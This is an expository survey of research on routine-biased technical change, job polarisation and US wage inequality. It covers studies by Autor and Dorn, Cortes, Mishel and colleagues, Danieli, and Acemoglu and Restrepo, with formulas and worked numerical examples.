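Acemoglu and Autor's regression compared groups of people whose pay could have diverged for many reasons besides the work they did in 1959. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn compared places instead. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties in which most residents also work, and tested whether the zones with the largest share of routine jobs in 1980 changed the most over the next 25 years.

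### Cheap goods and the demand for cleaners

Between 1980 and 2005, the real hourly pay of service workers with no college education rose by 11 log points, while the share of hours that all workers without a college education spent in service jobs rose from 12.9 to 19.8 percent. The rise in pay is surprising if computers pushed clerks and machine operators into cleaning and care work, since the added workers might be expected to lower pay in those jobs. Autor and Dorn's explanation starts with what households buy.

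Their model has two products. Services, such as cleaning and cooking, need only manual labour. Goods need graduates and routine work, which people or computers can do:

Y_g = L_a^(1 − β) × (L_r^μ + K^μ)^(β/μ)

Y_g is the output of goods, L_a is graduates' labour, L_r is routine labour and K is computer capital. β and μ lie between 0 and 1, and a higher μ means that computers replace routine workers more easily. Workers without degrees can do either routine or service work.

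Cheaper computers make goods cheaper. What happens next depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between goods and services in household spending. Suppose households spend half their money on each and the price of goods halves. If ε is 0.5, they buy somewhat more goods, but the share of their money that goes to services rises to 59 percent. If ε is 2, they switch heavily to goods and the services share falls to 33 percent. Autor and Dorn show that, as computers become ever cheaper, all workers without degrees eventually move into services if

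1/ε > (β − μ)/β

The right-hand side is always below 1, so the condition holds whenever ε is 1 or less, which is what economists mean when they call goods and services poor substitutes. It can also hold when ε is somewhat higher. For example, if β is 0.5 and μ is 0.2, it holds for any ε below about 1.67. When the condition holds, demand for services grows fast enough to raise pay in service jobs relative to routine ones, even though more people are competing for service work.

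To test this, Autor and Dorn scored occupations by how much routine work they involved relative to manual and abstract work. They classed the top-scoring third of employment as routine and calculated the share of each zone's workers in those jobs. A zone's routine share in 1980 might reflect a temporary boom, so they predicted it from the zone's mix of industries in 1950 and the share of routine jobs in each industry in other states that year. For example, if 30 percent of a zone's workers were in insurance and 70 percent in farming, and 60 percent of insurance jobs and 10 percent of farming jobs in other states were routine, the zone's predicted share would be 25 percent. They used this prediction as an instrument to isolate the part of the routine share that came from long-standing local specialisation.

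Zones with higher routine shares adopted computers faster, moved more of their less educated workers into service jobs, attracted more graduates, and saw faster wage growth at both ends of the distribution. This is the best evidence that the changes in jobs and wages had the same cause. National policies, such as a freeze in the federal minimum wage, apply everywhere, so they can't easily explain why some places changed more than others.

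The instrument is less convincing against explanations that also vary by zone. A zone that specialised in steel or textiles in 1950 had many routine jobs, but it may also have had strong unions or later faced a lot of import competition. The design also measures only differences between zones. If service jobs grew by 3 points in one zone and 2 in another, it may explain the 1-point difference, but not the 2 points of growth they shared.

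### People who stayed and people who left

Data on places or census groups cannot show what happened to individual workers. Cortes (2012), in *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, followed Americans from 1976 to 2007 using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same people repeatedly. In his model, workers differ in ability, and occupations are routine, non-routine manual or non-routine cognitive. When the price of routine work falls, the most able routine workers should move to cognitive jobs and the least able to manual ones.

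That is what he found. To measure pay without being misled by these departures, he split each wage into parts:

log wage = premium for the occupation that year + the worker's own value in that occupation + temporary variation

If a worker's value in an occupation stays the same, any change in their pay between two years in that occupation reflects the change in the occupation's premium. By this measure, between 1976 and the mid-2000s, the premium fell by 17 percent for routine occupations and rose by 25 percent for cognitive ones, both relative to manual occupations.

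People who left routine work compare with those who stayed as follows:

| Move out of routine work | Pay growth relative to stayers after 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| To a manual job | About 14% lower | 5 to 12% higher |
| To a cognitive job | 6 to 12% higher | 14 to 16% higher |

The first row is surprising because displaced workers are usually thought to fall into worse jobs for good. The workers in this row did take a loss at first. Cortes (2019) reports the same long-run result for men in a later review, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*. But people choose when to move, and some will have left because they had a good offer, so the table does not show what a typical stayer would have gained by leaving. It also compares everyone with stayers, whose pay was doing badly.

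The estimated premium depends on the assumption that workers' skills do not change. If managers learn more on the job than clerks do, their pay will grow faster even when demand is steady. Cortes got similar results when he let skills vary with age. He also assumed that a fall in the routine premium lowers the pay of every routine worker by the same percentage, which later research disputes.

### Jobs changed smoothly and wages did not

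Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) argued in *Don't Blame the Robots*, an Economic Policy Institute working paper, that even if computers had polarised jobs, this did not explain wages. They took no position on whether computers had done so.

High-wage occupations were already growing in the 1960s and 1970s, from 20.9 percent of American employment in 1959 to about 25 percent in 1979. Middle-wage occupations shrank throughout 1959 to 2007, whether inequality was stable or growing. Lower-tail inequality, by contrast, changed abruptly. Among women, the median wage rose from 1.47 times the 10th percentile in 1979 to 1.91 times in 1988, and then the gap stopped widening. A steady decline in middle-wage jobs does not easily explain such a sudden stop.

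In data from the Current Population Survey, employment held up better in low-wage occupations than in middle-wage ones in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. But wages at the bottom gained on the median only in the 1990s, and fell behind it in the other two decades. Supporters of the task-based account can reply that the minimum wage was losing value in the 1980s, so demand for low-wage work may have kept pay from falling further. That's plausible, but it implies that policy had the larger effect on low wages in that decade.

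Mishel and colleagues then tested whether changes in employment explain occupational pay, and whether occupational pay explains the overall wage distribution. If demand drives pay, occupations whose share of employment grows should see faster wage growth, and changes in occupations' pay should match changes in the overall distribution. They ranked occupations by 1979 wage and compared changes at each percentile of the ranking. Changes in employment explained about 1 percent of the variation in occupational wage growth in the 1980s and less than 1 percent in the 1990s. In the 2000s the relationship was slightly negative. Changes in occupational pay explained 11.7 percent of the variation in wage growth across the overall distribution in the 1980s, and less than 3 percent after that.

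They had two further objections to Autor and Dorn's focus on service jobs. Nearly all the growth in service workers' pay came in the late 1990s, when the service share of employment was flat, and most of the growth in that share came in the 2000s, when their pay was falling. The rise in the service share from 12.9 to 19.8 percent also counts only workers with no college education, who fell from 58.4 percent of the workforce in 1979 to 38.9 percent in 2007. Multiplying the shares shows that less educated service workers hardly grew as a proportion of all workers, from about 7.5 to 7.7 percent. Much of the apparent shift into service jobs therefore came from a shrinking pool of less educated workers.

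Rising education was a national trend, so it does not explain why Autor and Dorn found a larger shift in zones with more routine jobs. But it weakens their result as an explanation of the national figures. The timing of changes in service pay also counts against their explanation, because low unemployment in the late 1990s explains it more easily than a long, steady rise in consumer demand for services.

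Mishel and colleagues measured how much of the rise in the variance of log wages came from differences between more than 250 occupations. For men, these differences explained 32.7 percent of the rise between 1989 and 2000 and 17.0 percent between 2000 and 2007. For women, the figures were 6.0 and 9.9 percent. They concluded that the vast majority of the increase in inequality occurred within occupations.

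This conclusion is firmer for some groups than others. The calculation attributes to occupations only the inequality that age, region, marital status and race don't explain, so it counts the effects of those characteristics as inequality within occupations. When Mishel and colleagues also removed those effects and adjusted for changes in the make-up of the workforce, only 25.5 percent of the rise in men's wage inequality between 1989 and 2000 remained. More than half remained for women in both periods and for men after 2000. Occupations and demographic differences therefore best explain the rise in men's wage inequality in the 1990s, the decade that the task-based account was designed to explain.

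### Average pay is the wrong price

Growth in jobs and growth in occupational pay are only weakly linked because an occupation's average pay changes when the people in it change. German records showed how large this effect can be. Cortes's results suggest that it matters in the United States too, because the people leaving routine jobs came disproportionately from the top and bottom of the ability range. He estimates that the routine premium fell by 17 percent when the people are held fixed, a clear loss that averages partly hide.

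Michael Böhm reached a similar result in *The Price of Polarization* (2020) without following anyone from job to job. He compared two generations of young American men who had taken aptitude tests as teenagers, one working in the late 1980s and the other in the late 2000s. Their scores predict the kind of work they are likely to do. If the price of routine tasks falls, men whose scores point towards routine work should lose ground, whichever job they end up in:

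wage growth of a talent group ≈ growth of routine price + (share in abstract work × growth of abstract price relative to routine) + (share in manual work × growth of manual price relative to routine)

Each share is the average of the group's shares in the two generations. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another do abstract work, and a tenth of both do manual work. If pay grew by 6 log points more in the first group, the price of abstract tasks must have risen by 20 log points relative to routine ones, because 0.3 × 20 is 6. With many combinations of scores, Böhm could estimate the relative prices of all three kinds of task. The price of routine tasks fell relative to the other two, as the task-based account predicts.

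The method assumes that people with a given test score are as productive at each task in one generation as in the next. It is still a useful check on Cortes's result, because it does not rely on the same people or the same assumptions about job changes. Together, the two studies show that Mishel and colleagues were too quick to conclude from average pay that demand for routine work had little effect on wages.

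However, they do not answer the objection about timing. Cortes's routine premium kept falling until the mid-2000s, but median wages stopped falling relative to low wages around 2000. A falling price for routine tasks also does not explain why pay inequality within an occupation would rise or fall.

### Technology that replaces skill

*Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality* (Danieli, 2026) begins with three facts that do not fit the usual theory of routine-biased technical change. First, routine workers used to be spread almost evenly across the lower half of the wage distribution, so a general fall in their pay should have lowered wages throughout that half. In the 1990s, however, the median lost ground to the 10th percentile. Second, this decline of the middle stopped around 2000, although routine jobs kept disappearing. Third, average pay in routine occupations fell only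 modestly compared with employment in them.

Danieli's explanation is that the technology replaced some of the skill that routine workers used. A cashier once needed arithmetic, and an administrator had to remember procedures and customers' details. Tills and databases now do much of this, so the cashier who was quick with numbers has lost an advantage over the one who was slow. Danieli writes the productivity of a routine worker as φ(θ, τ), where θ is skill and τ is the level of technology. Technology replaces skill if

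∂² log φ / ∂θ ∂τ < 0

This means that as technology improves, an extra unit of skill adds a smaller percentage to what a worker produces. In the models of Cortes and of Acemoglu and Autor, by contrast, technology changes every routine worker's pay by the same percentage.

Suppose three routine workers earn $12, $15 and $20 an hour because of differences in skill. If everyone's pay falls by 5 percent, the log gaps between them stay the same. But if technology halves those gaps and the lowest paid still earns $12, the other two earn $13.42 and $15.49. The worker who earned $20, near the middle of the national distribution, loses the most and may leave for a managerial or technical job. Cheaper routine output also raises demand for manual and abstract work, which helps workers at both ends of the distribution.

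If the process continues, skill eventually matters less in routine jobs than in manual ones. Routine jobs then attract the least skilled workers, and further improvements in technology hurt people near the bottom, because most middle-wage workers have left those jobs. The same kind of technical change can therefore narrow lower-tail inequality at first, as happened before about 2000, and later widen it again, as happened afterwards.

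To test the model, Danieli estimated

log wage = pay level for the occupation and year + α × θ + an allowance for experience

for workers in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics from 1980 to 2017. θ is a fixed measure of each worker's skill, and α, the return to skill, can differ between occupations and years. The usual method, which Cortes's resembles, keeps the return constant over time. Because each person's θ comes from only a few wage reports, Danieli used years of schooling as an instrument. In effect, this compares groups of people with different schooling, so that errors in individual estimates average out.

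The return to skill in routine occupations more than halved between 1987 and 2017. It fell much less in abstract occupations and hardly changed in manual ones. Changes in the return within an occupation depend almost entirely on people who stayed in it, so departures of better-paid workers do not explain the fall. The average skill of routine workers, measured against others who entered the labour market at the same time, also fell steadily and by 2015 was below that of manual workers. Danieli estimates that routine workers in 2017 would have earned 6 percent more if they had been as skilled as those of 1980.

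Most of this decline came from new workers starting out in other kinds of work, rather than from existing workers switching, such as clerks becoming cleaners or managers. In the early 1980s nearly half of middle-skilled people who joined the workforce took routine jobs, and after 2010 about a third did.

### Counting polarisation with skewness

Showing that a mechanism exists does not show how much it explains. Earlier attempts to divide up changes in wages had found little role for occupations, because they looked mainly for changes in the average pay of each one. Danieli used skewness, the average cube of each log wage's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It rises when wages at the top and bottom grow faster than those in the middle. It also splits exactly into three parts:

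skewness = average within occupations + skewness of occupations' average wages + 3 × covariance between an occupation's average wage and its wage variance

Two equally large occupations can illustrate the last part. Average pay is half a standard deviation below the national mean in one and half a standard deviation above it in the other. Each has a variance of 0.75, and total variance is 1. If the variance falls to 0.65 in the low-paid occupation and rises to 0.85 in the high-paid one, the averages and total variance stay the same, but skewness rises from 0 to 0.15. In the low-paid occupation, pay rises for the worst-paid workers and falls for the best-paid. The opposite happens in the high-paid occupation, so workers in the middle of the national distribution lose ground to those at both ends.

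Between 1992 and 2002, this covariance accounted for 79 percent of the rise in the skewness of American wages. Changes in occupations' average pay accounted for 15 percent and changes unrelated to occupations for 7 percent. A uniform fall in pay for routine work should have shown up mainly in the occupational averages. Danieli concludes that skill-replacing technology can explain 93 percent of the trend.

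That figure is too high because it counts every change that involves occupations, including the 15 percent that simpler theories also predict. In Danieli's calculations, low-paid and high-paid occupations also contributed about equally to the covariance. Falling inequality in low-paid jobs, the model's distinctive prediction, therefore accounts for roughly 40 percent of the rise in skewness. The model also predicts more inequality in abstract jobs, because less skilled workers join them, but bonuses and very high pay for a few people would have the same effect.

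Increases in the minimum wage may also explain part of the fall in inequality among the low-paid. Cashiers, who made up 1.9 percent of the workforce, contributed more to the fall than any other occupation. Many of them earn close to the federal minimum wage, which rose in 1996 and 1997, and a higher minimum also compresses pay within a job. Danieli replies that a minimum wage should have had a similar effect in service occupations, where variance fell less. This is a fair argument about the overall pattern, but cashiers are a poor example to support it.

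The study does not identify a causal effect, as Danieli acknowledges. The best outside support comes from Paul Gaggl and Greg Wright, who used a natural experiment in which only some firms were exposed to new technology and found that pay among routine workers in those firms became more equal. The explanation fits other rich countries less well. They also lost routine jobs, but with few exceptions, such as Israel, their lower-tail inequality did not fall and rise as it did in the United States. Danieli suggests that stronger labour market institutions mattered more there, which would mean that the technology's effect on wages depends a good deal on the country.

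### Wider gaps between people in the same job

Andrés Erosa, Luisa Fuster, Gueorgui Kambourov and Richard Rogerson were more sceptical in 2025. They used a Roy model, in which each person's productivity varies by occupation and people choose the job that suits them best. When the price of an occupation's skills rises in this model, it draws in workers from elsewhere, many of them less good at the work than those already there. They found that changes in these prices mattered for the number of people in each occupation and for average pay, but played almost no part in the rise in inequality. They attributed the rise to wider differences in productivity among people in the same occupation.

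A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 percent of workers have manual jobs, 50 percent routine jobs and 30 percent abstract jobs, with average log wages of 2.5, 2.8 and 3.2. Within each occupation, the standard deviation of log wages is 0.5. Total variance is then about 0.31, of which differences between the three occupations account for only 0.06. A large rise in abstract pay, of 10 log points, adds about 0.02 to total variance, while an increase in the standard deviation within each occupation from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.05. In a Roy model, newcomers to abstract work also lower its average pay, so the effect of the higher price is even smaller.

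This supports Mishel and colleagues' main point that changes between occupations are too small to explain most of the rise in inequality. It is compatible with Danieli's results because Erosa and colleagues ask why wages became more spread out, while Danieli asks why the middle lost ground to both ends. In the example with two occupations, the shape of the distribution changed but total variance did not.

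Wider productivity differences are an incomplete explanation, though. In a competitive Roy model, a person who earns more than someone else in the same occupation must be more productive, apart from temporary differences and errors in the data. If the other person earns less because their employer pays badly and it is hard to leave, the gap still appears in the model as a difference in productivity. The result therefore shows where most of the rise in inequality occurred, but not what caused it.

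### Employers, policy and machines

For the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that American policy weakened workers' bargaining position by letting unions decline, leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerating high unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated the argument in May. It does not require employers to have become more powerful. *What labor market changes have generated inequality and wage suppression*, also from the Institute, describes employers' power as large but roughly constant, and workers as less able to resist it.

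The disagreement starts with how wages are set. In the competitive models used by Katz and Murphy or by Acemoglu and Autor, a group whose pay rises while its numbers grow must be in greater demand. Bivens and Zipperer object that this demand is only inferred. Changing jobs is hard, since it means looking for work, rearranging childcare and perhaps losing health insurance, so an employer can pay workers somewhat less than the value of what they produce without losing all of them. With this monopsony power, as economists call it, the same job can pay a range of wages, and unions or a minimum wage can determine where in that range pay ends up.

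Bivens and Zipperer argue that technology can lower wages without changing the demand for skill. Employers can get people to work hard by paying them well, so that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Electronic recorders in long-haul trucks make watching cheaper. They were introduced to enforce rest periods, but companies now use them to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. Drivers could use the same recorders to prove that they had waited hours at a port and should be paid for it. Bivens and Zipperer think a strong union would have won them that pay.

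Slow productivity growth since the early 2000s is weaker evidence against the technology explanation than it looks. They argue that it is hard to reconcile with rapid technical change, but automation can lower some people's pay without raising productivity much. This happens in the three-group model when machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace.

They also calculate the share of total employment that shifted between occupations in each decade, as half the sum of the absolute changes in about 250 occupations' shares. It was 13.2 percent in the 1970s, 9.3 percent in the 1990s and 6.3 percent in the 2000s. The decline counts against the idea that computers caused unusually large upheavals. It is weaker evidence against the task-based account, in which much of the change happens inside occupations and the kind of jobs that shrink matters more than how many people move.

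Bivens and Zipperer argue that the college premium rose after 1980 mainly because growth in the supply of graduates slowed, so technology was not the driving force. But the supply of graduates was still growing faster than that of other workers, which on its own should have lowered the premium. In a competitive market, demand for graduates must therefore have grown faster still. The alternative is that institutions held up graduates' pay better than other workers', which Bivens and Zipperer would need to show directly.

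The institute's argument is stronger for low wages. Pay for service workers rose when unemployment was low in the late 1990s, and the minimum wage explains part of the growth in inequality at the bottom in the 1980s. Many other rich countries lost middle-wage jobs, but their wages rarely polarised as American wages did in the 1990s. If similar machines had such different effects on pay, institutions must account for some of the difference.

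The upper half is harder to explain this way. The minimum wage has no obvious effect on the gap between engineers and clerks, which grew for decades. The decline of unions is a better candidate, since it hurt many people in the middle. But Danieli argues that industry probably predicts union membership better than occupation does, and when Danieli split the rise in skewness by industry instead, much more of it remained unexplained. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, also find no major role for deunionisation or rising market power. Neither finding rules out an effect on pay within occupations, where most of the growth in inequality took place for women and, after 2000, for men.

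Technology and bargaining power can also work together. Suppose a union has won bookkeepers $25 an hour, and new software could do the same work for $22. The employer can then refuse to pay more than $22, and the bookkeepers may accept it to keep their jobs. The software has cut their pay by 12 percent even if the firm never buys it. Because productivity has not risen and no task has moved to a machine, researchers measuring automation would miss the loss, and those studying bargaining would attribute it to a weaker union.

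## From 2018: automation as the loss of tasks

In the 2011 model, machines that take over tasks can lower the pay of the people who used to do them. To measure how much this happened, researchers need to know how many tasks each group of workers lost. From 2018, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo rebuilt the theory around that quantity. They define automation as an expansion of the set of tasks done by capital (machines and software). The two-skill model can represent a better welding torch, which makes welders more productive at a task they keep, but not a welding robot, which takes the task away from them.

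### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Automation has two opposite effects on the workers it replaces. The displacement effect lowers their pay, because they must compete for the remaining tasks. The productivity effect raises everyone's pay, because cheaper production makes people richer, so they buy more of what workers still produce.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, work out both effects for two groups of workers and many tasks. Suppose machines take over a proportion D of low-skill workers' tasks and do them for a proportion π less than the workers cost. Low-skill and high-skill workers earn shares s_L and s_H of national income, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between them. For small changes, the results come to roughly:

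rise in premium = D/σ

rise in productivity = s_L × D × π

The premium depends on how many tasks the low-skill group loses, whatever the machines save. The saving determines how much the economy gains, and in this model all of the gain goes to workers:

rise in productivity = s_L × rise in low-skill wage + s_H × rise in high-skill wage

Together, the equations imply that the low-skill wage rises only if π is greater than s_H/(σ × s_L). If σ is 1.41 and the two groups earn 40 and 25 percent of national income, machines have to cut costs by at least 44 percent. When machines take over 10 percent of low-skill tasks in this economy, the changes in percent are:

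| Cost saving | Productivity | Premium | Low-skill wage | High-skill wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.4 | +7.1 | −2.1 | +5.0 |
| 30% | +1.2 | +7.1 | −0.9 | +6.2 |
| 60% | +2.4 | +7.1 | +1.0 | +8.1 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo put the saving from industrial robots at about 30 percent, which in this example is too little to protect low-skill pay. They call technology that replaces workers without saving much "so-so automation". Robohub, a robotics news site, lists self-checkout machines and call-centre systems among the technologies that have replaced workers. A self-checkout machine does most of a cashier's work, but customers scan slowly and staff still have to help them, so the shop saves less than the cashier's wage.

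The premium rises in the table only because low-skill workers did the tasks that were automated. In the Industrial Revolution, machines replaced skilled artisans in spinning and weaving, and that kind of automation lowers the premium.

If machines only took tasks away, workers' share of national income would keep shrinking. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo added an opposing force, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. Examples include programming and most of today's engineering and back-office work. New tasks raise productivity and labour's share of income. They raise the college premium if graduates do them and lower it if other workers do.

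Automation and the invention of new tasks for people can balance each other in the long run. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to capital, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks. But if capital becomes too cheap relative to labour, machines in the model eventually take over every task.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that displacement reduced American demand for labour by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by about as much. Over the next thirty years, displacement rose to about 0.7 percent a year, while the contribution of new tasks fell to about 0.35 percent. On these figures, labour demand has weakened since the 1980s as much because of a shortage of new tasks as because of an excess of automation.

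### Too much productivity growth

In the two-skill model, technology cannot raise the skill premium much without also raising output a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo used this to show that the model can explain the rise in the premium only with more technical progress than the United States had. They measured actual progress by total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not account for.

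If graduates earn 17 percent of national income and become 1 percent more productive, output rises by about 0.17 percent. In general:

productivity growth = s_H × growth of B + s_L × growth of A

B and A are again the productivity of high-skill and low-skill workers, and the wage equations give only the growth of B/A. But if A never falls, B must grow at least as fast as B/A, so:

productivity growth ≥ s_H × growth of B/A

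Katz and Murphy's trend of 3.3 log points a year and their σ of 1.41 imply that B/A grew by 11.3 percent a year. At the start of their period, high-skill workers earned about 25 percent of all wages, and wages were about two-thirds of national income, so the high-skill share of national income, s_H, was about 17 percent. Multiplying 11.3 by 0.17 gives productivity growth of at least 1.9 percent a year. Actual productivity growth from 1963 to 1987 was 1.2 percent a year.

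Acemoglu and Restrepo, in the *Online Appendix for “Unpacking Skill Bias”*, repeat the calculation with other estimates. All figures are in percent a year:

| Estimates used | Growth of B/A | Implied productivity growth, starting s_H | Implied productivity growth, average s_H | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Murphy, 1963–1987 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Acemoglu and Autor, 1963–1992 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
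| Acemoglu and Autor, 1992–2008 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The third column is a cautious lower limit because high-skill workers' share of income was rising. In the second row, it exceeds actual growth by only 0.1 points. These limits also leave out any improvement that helped less educated workers and any other source of growth, so the conflict with actual growth is probably worse than it appears in the table.

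The seriousness of the productivity objection depends on σ. If σ is about 5, as Bowlus and colleagues estimate, the required growth in B/A is less than 1 percent a year. That implies productivity growth of only about 0.2 percent, in which case the objection can be ignored.

Automation can change the college premium a lot while saving little, whereas the two-skill model needs larger productivity gains. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, productivity in that model must rise by 0.83 percent to increase relative demand for graduates enough to lift the premium by 1 percent. With cost savings of 30 percent, automation could have produced the whole rise in relative demand between 1963 and 1987 with productivity growth of 0.54 percent a year.

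However, this calculation requires low-skill workers to lose tasks quickly. By the formula D/σ, a 3.3-point annual rise in the premium means that they lose about 4.7 percent of their tasks every year, or about two-thirds over 24 years. Some of those tasks could have gone to graduates instead of machines, and new tasks for graduates would reduce the loss needed to explain the rise. But if automation were the only cause, it would have had to be very fast, so the theory needs evidence of how many tasks machines took over.

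### Forty-four industries

Nobody counts tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred task losses from labour's share of each industry's income. They first worked out how much of the change in that share came from wages and the cost of capital. They treated any remaining fall over five years as displacement and any remaining rise as the creation of new tasks.

The labour share helps distinguish automation from other changes that also raise the premium. If new software lets graduates take over work from clerks without degrees, the premium rises, but the labour share in the model stays the same because the money still goes to workers. A rising premium together with a falling labour share therefore suggests that machines took over some of the work.

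Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the method to 44 American industries from 1947 to 2016, leaving out farming, mining, and oil and gas, where commodity prices make the labour share volatile. Between 1987 and 2016, industries with 10 percent more displacement increased their relative spending on college workers by 8 percent more. Displacement explained about 30 percent of the differences between industries in this increase.

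Before 1987, industries that created more new tasks shifted their spending towards workers without degrees. After 1987, 10 percent more new tasks were associated with a 7 percent larger shift towards graduates. If the measure is right, less educated workers lost tasks to machines faster than before and no longer got most of the new tasks that replaced them.

Displacement averaged 0.55 percent a year across these industries after 1987. Multiplying that by 0.8 implies that automation directly raised demand for graduates by 0.44 percent a year, less than a fifth of the total growth of about 2.4 percent. Automation would have raised productivity by only about 0.11 percent a year.

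### Five hundred groups of workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo got a much larger estimate in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (*Econometrica*, 2022), which compared groups of workers instead of industries. They divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race or ethnicity, and whether people were born in the United States, and estimated how many tasks each group had lost.

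Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in the supplement to that paper, give the formula, here in simpler notation:

task displacement of group g = Σ over industries [ω_gi × (R_gi/R_i) × fall in industry i's labour share]

ω_gi is the share of the group's wages that it earns in industry i. R_gi is the share of its pay in that industry that comes from routine jobs, and R_i is the same share for all the industry's workers. The last term is the percentage fall in the labour share, or just the part that automation caused.

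Suppose the labour share in car manufacturing falls from 60 to 48 percent, a fall of 20 percent, and routine jobs account for 40 percent of the industry's wages. If machines took over only routine work, they must have taken over half of it. A group that earns 80 percent of its pay in the industry from routine jobs has lost 40 percent of its tasks there, and a group that earns 20 percent from them has lost 10 percent. If the first group earns half its wages in car manufacturing and the other half in an industry whose labour share did not change, its task displacement across both industries is 20 percent.

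They then estimated how closely displacement matched each group's wage growth from 1980 to 2016:

wage growth of group = constant − b × task displacement + allowances for other influences

Without controls, b is about 1.6, so a group that lost 10 percent more of its tasks than another saw its pay grow about 16 percent less. Adding controls changes the estimate somewhat, but task displacement still accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups.

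One control is the growth of the industries where each group worked, since a group may have done badly because its industries shrank. Other controls cover the two parts of the formula separately, since a group might have fallen behind because it did routine work in any industry, or because it worked in industries where labour's share fell, whatever its job. Neither factor removes the effect of displacement, which is largest for groups that did routine work in industries that were automating. Groups with high displacement after 1980 also had no worse wage growth than others between 1950 and 1980, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline.

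When the regression leaves out task displacement, having a degree predicts much faster wage growth after 1980. Most of that advantage disappears once displacement is included. On this view, a degree raised relative pay mainly because graduates did less of the work that machines took over, and only slightly because education in general became more valuable. But displacement and education are closely related, because most routine workers had no degree. Their effects can be separated only through differences between people with the same education, such as younger and older men with high-school diplomas, so this result could be overstated.

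The 50 to 70 percent refers only to differences between the groups' average wages. Most of the variation in pay lies within these groups, so the finding does not mean that automation caused more than half of the rise in overall inequality. The industry estimate of less than a fifth is not directly comparable, because it concerns the average growth in demand for graduates, while the group estimate measures how well displacement predicts which groups did better or worse.

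### Losses that spread to other workers

The regression compares groups, so its constant absorbs anything that changes everyone's pay, including the productivity effect. The regression therefore cannot show whether automation lowered any group's real wage. It also partly misses the effect of displaced workers competing for other people's tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call these spillovers ripple effects. They estimated them by assuming that similar groups, such as those that hold similar jobs, compete with each other more. Suppose that each 10 percent of tasks a group loses lowers its own wage by 7 percent and the wage of a similar group by 2 percent. If one group loses 20 percent of its tasks and the other loses 5 percent, the first group's wage falls by 15 percent, with 14 from its own losses and 1 from the other's. The second group's wage falls by 7.5 percent, with 3.5 from its own losses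 and 4 from the first group's. Without spillovers, the wages would have fallen by 14 and 3.5 percent, so spillovers increase total losses but narrow the gap between the groups.

Automation still explains about half of the change in relative wages between groups when spillovers, the productivity effect and shifts between industries are included. It lowered the real pay of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8 percent and that of women without one by 2.3 percent. These figures depend on the full model, including the 30 percent cost saving, so they are less certain than the regression results.

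### Reading automation from the labour share

The main doubt about this research is that labour's share of income can fall for reasons other than automation. Suppose an industry has $100 of income and pays $60 in wages. If its union collapses and the wage bill falls to $54, the labour share has fallen by 10 percent, and the formula counts this as lost tasks even though nobody's work has changed. Because the same workers are now paid less, the regression would show a link between "displacement" and wages that has nothing to do with machines. The labour share also falls when a firm raises its prices because it has fewer competitors, or moves its assembly work abroad.

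Acemoglu and Restrepo answered this in two ways. First, instead of the total fall in each industry's labour share, they used only the part predicted by its adoption of industrial robots, specialised machinery and software. These technologies explain about half of the differences between industries in that fall, and the results barely changed. Second, they added measures of market power, union decline and import competition to the regression, without much effect on the coefficient on task displacement. The first answer is stronger because it uses direct evidence of machines. But it doesn't fully rule out the union explanation, since heavily unionised industries such as car manufacturing also bought the most robots.

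Plant-level data support the link between automation and a lower labour share. *Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity* (2023) compares American factories using an index of how advanced their technology is. With controls for industry, plant size and age, and unionisation, a 1 percent higher index is associated with a 0.04 to 0.08 percent lower production labour share. The share is lower because output per production worker is 0.12 to 0.14 percent higher, while the average production wage is only 0.08 to 0.09 percent higher.

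The higher wages don't rule out displacement, because a plant's average wage, like an occupation's, also rises when its lowest-paid workers leave. Factories with high wages may also have more reason to automate. A comparison between plants can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither contradicts the estimates for the 500 groups, which follow types of worker wherever they go.

Two of the formula's assumptions are harder to check. The first is that machines took over only routine work, which is hard to measure. The second is that every group within an industry lost the same proportion of its routine tasks. If employers replaced older routine workers first, for example, the formula would understate older workers' losses and overstate younger workers' losses.

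The theory is also consistent with almost any rate of productivity growth, so productivity figures alone cannot refute it. Rapid growth would mean that automation cut costs a lot, and slow growth that it was "so-so" and cut them only a little.

### Which tasks are worth automating

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure which groups lost tasks without explaining why machines took over those tasks and left others alone. Acemoglu and Loebbing's explanation, that low pay makes the simplest work unprofitable to automate, comes from a condition on costs. The lowest-skilled workers keep the simplest task as long as

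w₀/ψ₀ < c/ψ_K

Here w₀ is the workers' hourly wage and ψ₀ is how much of the task they do in an hour, while c is the cost of a unit of capital and ψ_K is how much of the task that unit does. The inequality holds if the workers are cheap enough or the machine is bad enough at the task.

Complex work is highly paid, but it is safe because it is so expensive to automate. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a cleaner's work for $15, an hour of a clerk's for $12 and an hour of an engineer's for $450. If the three earn $10, $20 and $45 an hour, the firm replaces only the clerk. The cleaner keeps the job because of the low wage, not because the work is hard to automate.

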